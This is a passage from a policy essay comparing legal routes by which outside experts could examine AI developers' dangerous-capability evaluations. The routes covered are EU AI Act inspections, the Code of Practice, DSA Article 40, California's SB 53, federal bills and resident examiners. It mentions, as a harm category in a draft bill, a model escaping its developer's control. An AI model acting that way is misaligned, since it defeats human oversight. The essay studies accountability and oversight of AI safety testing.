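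Having a second team repeat the assessment is most useful when the result depends on expert judgement. The new team would receive the model's raw answers without the first team's marks or conclusions. When only three people judge how much a model helps with chemical weapons, another three could easily reach a different result. The challenger should be able to choose some of the second team's members, because two panels picked by the developer may share the developer's view of what counts as dangerous.

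Adding more teams to check the same material helps only up to a point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20% of the faults in a developer's tests don't show in the material it hands over, and each team independently misses 30% of the rest. One team would find 56% of all the faults, two would find 73% between them, and no number of teams could find more than 80%. Later teams would add little, and each would increase the number of people who had read dangerous answers. Asking the developer for a missing set of records could help more than hiring a third team.

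Publishing scores and methods is the cheapest arrangement and lets the most critics check the findings, but some scores need to be less detailed. An attacker might use a detailed breakdown by topic to choose a model for a particular step in building a weapon, so a developer could publish scores for broader topics and give the full breakdown to cleared experts.

The virologist would do best to start with the published method and ask for the dangerous answers only if the dispute depends on them. If she objects that the model had too little time, the developer's staff can rerun the test with more. But if she thinks they marked correct answers as wrong, someone on her side has to read the answers.

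## Who could force an AI developer to admit a challenger?

Michael Barr read Toyota's code because a judge had the power to order Toyota to show it and to jail him if he leaked it. Edwin Lyman read parts of Catawba's guard plan because Duke needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to load its fuel. In both cases, someone other than the company holding the evidence could order disclosure and punish misuse.

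AI developers don't need a licence to release a model in the United States or the European Union, and the public-health group has no lawsuit. The group would need a law that gives someone power similar to that of a licensing agency or a court. The law's usefulness to the group would depend on whether an outsider can apply, who decides what she needs to see, whether anyone can appeal, who pays, and what happens to someone who leaks.

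### The European Commission's inspectors

The European Commission has the broadest powers now in force. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information. If these don't settle whether a company is obeying the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, Article 92 allows it to test the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

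These testing powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). On paper, the powers go much further than the copyright orders against OpenAI. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it answers. It can also ask for the same access the developer's own staff have. It can make the developer switch off any logging of the inspectors' work, which would keep the company from learning what they suspect.

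It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers yet.

The public-health group has no right to demand an inspection, but the virologist could apply to become an inspector. The Commission recruits experts through public calls and may keep a standing list of them. It can also choose inspectors from the scientific panel that advises it on AI. To judge an expert's independence, it looks at her ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The criteria don't mention ties to a company's critics, so her work for the group would not obviously rule her out. Once appointed, however, she would work for the Commission, which would decide what she tested, and she could not tell the group what she found.

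Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and those who help it to protect trade secrets and public security, and to request only data they strictly need. The Commission must consider an expert's information security before appointing her, and can dismiss her if her security becomes inadequate. The implementing regulation sets no fine for an expert who leaks, so any further penalty would have to come from her contract or other laws. The developer can object to her with reasons, but cannot veto her appointment.

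The regulation provides for opposing experts only on the developer's side. When the Commission issues preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions. The terms resemble an attorneys'-eyes-only order. The developer must name a limited number of people in advance, none of them its employees, and they may use the documents only for that case and related proceedings. If one of them joins the developer or another company in the same market within three years after the investigation ends, both that person and the developer must tell the Commission.

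A group that sent the Commission evidence against the developer would have no such right. The regulation mentions only complainants that build products on the model, and these companies can comment before the Commission closes a case. The Commission could copy its existing terms to let a challenger's outside expert read the developer's documents, though this might require changing the AI Act.

### An application that the developer decides

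The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to appoint independent outside evaluators before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none.

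The Code's post-release terms are closer to what a challenger needs. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the models' written reasoning if available. They must publish criteria for assessing applications, so the virologist could apply. The developer may not train on her questions without permission. If she follows the Code's conditions, the developer may not retaliate against her for publishing, and it normally can't delay her findings for more than 30 business days.

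But the developer writes the criteria and chooses among the applicants, and the Code gives a rejected applicant no appeal. A company that dislikes the public-health group could give every place to friendlier evaluators and still keep its promise. The Code is also vague about how deep "adequate" access has to be.

### What researchers can get from social networks

Europe already has a better application process for a different industry. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can include a campaign group that does scientific research. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep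 the data secure, and explain why they need it to study a large-scale risk in the EU.

If the regulator approves her, the platform must provide the data. It has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that refused the virologist's request for logs would have to offer her an alternative that served her purpose.

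Article 40 applies to an AI model only if the model is part of a platform or search engine that the law covers. Researchers must also publish their results free of charge. That requirement would suit a study of how often people ask a chatbot about weapons, but not one that involves reading detailed answers about a virus.

### California's ban on misleading claims

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require an outside audit or give challengers access to any files.

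It does, however, forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The state could then demand evidence through discovery, and it would need experts, possibly including the virologist, to read it. The public-health group's best route in the United States may therefore be to persuade the attorney general that a published claim is misleading. The law also helps preserve evidence, because a developer that redacts a required document must keep the full text for five years.

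New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Massachusetts may go further. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a state Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Developers would still choose the evaluators unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

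### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text suggests that Congress or regulators might later turn the promises into law.

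In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026) correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, though her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

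Federal employees also test models. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The government therefore already gets the access the virologist wants, but developers provide it by agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration's framework for evaluating models is voluntary and that the White House would not publish it. A challenger would have to find out what the government tested before arguing that it tested the wrong thing.

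Congress has a stronger tool, because its committees can issue subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar requested Anthropic's incident logs, but an individual member can't compel a company to answer. A committee could demand the same logs and ask outside experts to help read them. But a committee would be a poor place for hazardous evidence, because the US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they disclose in debate.

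### Two bills in Congress

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the amount did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or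 serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the company security provisions in Anthropic's draft bill good but the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act has standards or licensing for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. The draft would also require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it doesn't require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

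Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator the developer picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would then have to build its case against the developer largely from what that evaluator had noticed.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the company would revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. In December he said that he had not read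 the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

In a hearing on whether to block a model, the department's experts would serve as opposing experts, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. But only the government could start such a hearing, and only over an imminent disaster. The virologist's dispute comes much earlier, when people still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc describes any way for a challenger to seek evidence under the bills.

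Both bills would also override SB 53 and similar state laws on advanced AI, according to Hashim. The public-health group could lose its most promising route unless Congress kept California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or wrote its own.

### How the existing arrangements compare

| | Can an outsider apply? | Who decides what she needs? | Is there an appeal? | Who pays? | What is the penalty for a leak? |
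|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act inspections | Only to work as the Commission's expert | The Commission | The developer can go to the EU's courts | Presumably the Commission | Dismissal, and whatever her contract or other laws add |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to the developer | The developer | No | The developer gives free access, but need not pay for her time | Possibly a lawsuit from the developer |
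| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Yes, to a national regulator | The regulator | The platform can ask for changes, and national courts may hear disputes | The researcher or her funders | Loss of access, and possibly penalties under privacy law |
| California's SB 53 | No | A judge, if the attorney general sues | Through the courts | The state, for its own experts | Punishment by the court, if she breaks a protective order |
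| White House Accord | No | The developer and its auditor | No | The developer | Whatever the contract provides |

Only the Digital Services Act lets an outsider with her own question ask a public authority for evidence that a company doesn't want to share, and it was not written for AI models. None of the five lets a challenger do all three things Lyman could do at Catawba: read secret documents, use them to argue against the company, and get a ruling from judges.

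### The case for resident examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's team in its offices to resident bank examiners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Federal examiners work full time inside the largest US banks, and fees on the industry cover much of the cost. An examiner who reveals a bank's borrowers without permission can go to prison for up to a year. The bank can't choose its examiners, send them home or refuse them its records. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to a category it may redact.

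Real resident examiners could study a model while its developer was still training it, and notice when a safeguard stopped working. A small permanent team would also expose sensitive evidence to fewer people than a new group of experts for every dispute. If one agency examined every developer, it could run the same tests at each. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has complained that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

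The main objection is that the public would learn very little. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and even the bank normally can't publish them. An examiner who goes easy on a company, perhaps after years of working beside its staff, may never have to defend that judgement to a critic. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Depositors could not have known about the supervisors' findings.

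Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course. Private auditors would examine developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would answer Bullock's worry that auditors would compete to offer the easiest audit, since those who did could lose the right to audit. But it would not give critics a way to test an auditor's conclusion.

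Anthropic has promised its own proposal, with a target date of December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. Anthropic does not appear to have released it as of early December. A useful test will be whether the proposal would still let a developer end an evaluator's access after a finding the developer disliked.

### The case for a right to challenge

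A right of challenge would work more like a nuclear licensing hearing. A group with a specific, supported objection to a safety claim could bring it to a tribunal, and the tribunal could order the developer to show the relevant evidence to the group's approved expert.

The argument for admitting a challenger is that official reviewers tend to share the company's assumptions. NASA accepted Toyota's figure for memory use, but Barr's team found it was wrong. At Catawba, the regulator's staff supported Duke's exemptions, while three judges who heard Lyman's evidence thought the plant needed further measures. Although the commissioners later disagreed with the judges, there would have been no hearing without an opponent. A resident examiner might have found the same problems, but Lyman's side had a reason to keep looking after the staff were satisfied.

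Opponents of such a right would worry most about delay. Duke waited about two years for permission to test its plutonium fuel. An AI developer that had to wait that long before each release would effectively have to stop releasing models. A rival could also pay for objections just to slow the developer down. The tribunal could let the developer release the model while the case went on, but the model might be outdated by the time of the ruling.

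Late rulings would do less harm in disputes about method, because developers reuse their tests. If the virologist showed that a developer gave its model too little time on a biology task, the developer could correct the test before assessing its next model, even if the ruling came too late for the one she had examined. The tribunal could consider stopping a release only in separate emergency proceedings, so that a rival would gain little from funding a weak objection.

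Cost would still keep many challengers out. Fees on developers could pay for a limited number of opposing experts, as fees on banks pay for examiners. The tribunal, not the developer, would choose which cases to fund. Resident examiners could also make these cases cheaper because they would already know the company's files. They could tell the tribunal whether a record existed and whether a smaller sample would answer the virologist's question. She would be much more likely to ask for the right document than Lyman, who had to guess what the secret orders contained.
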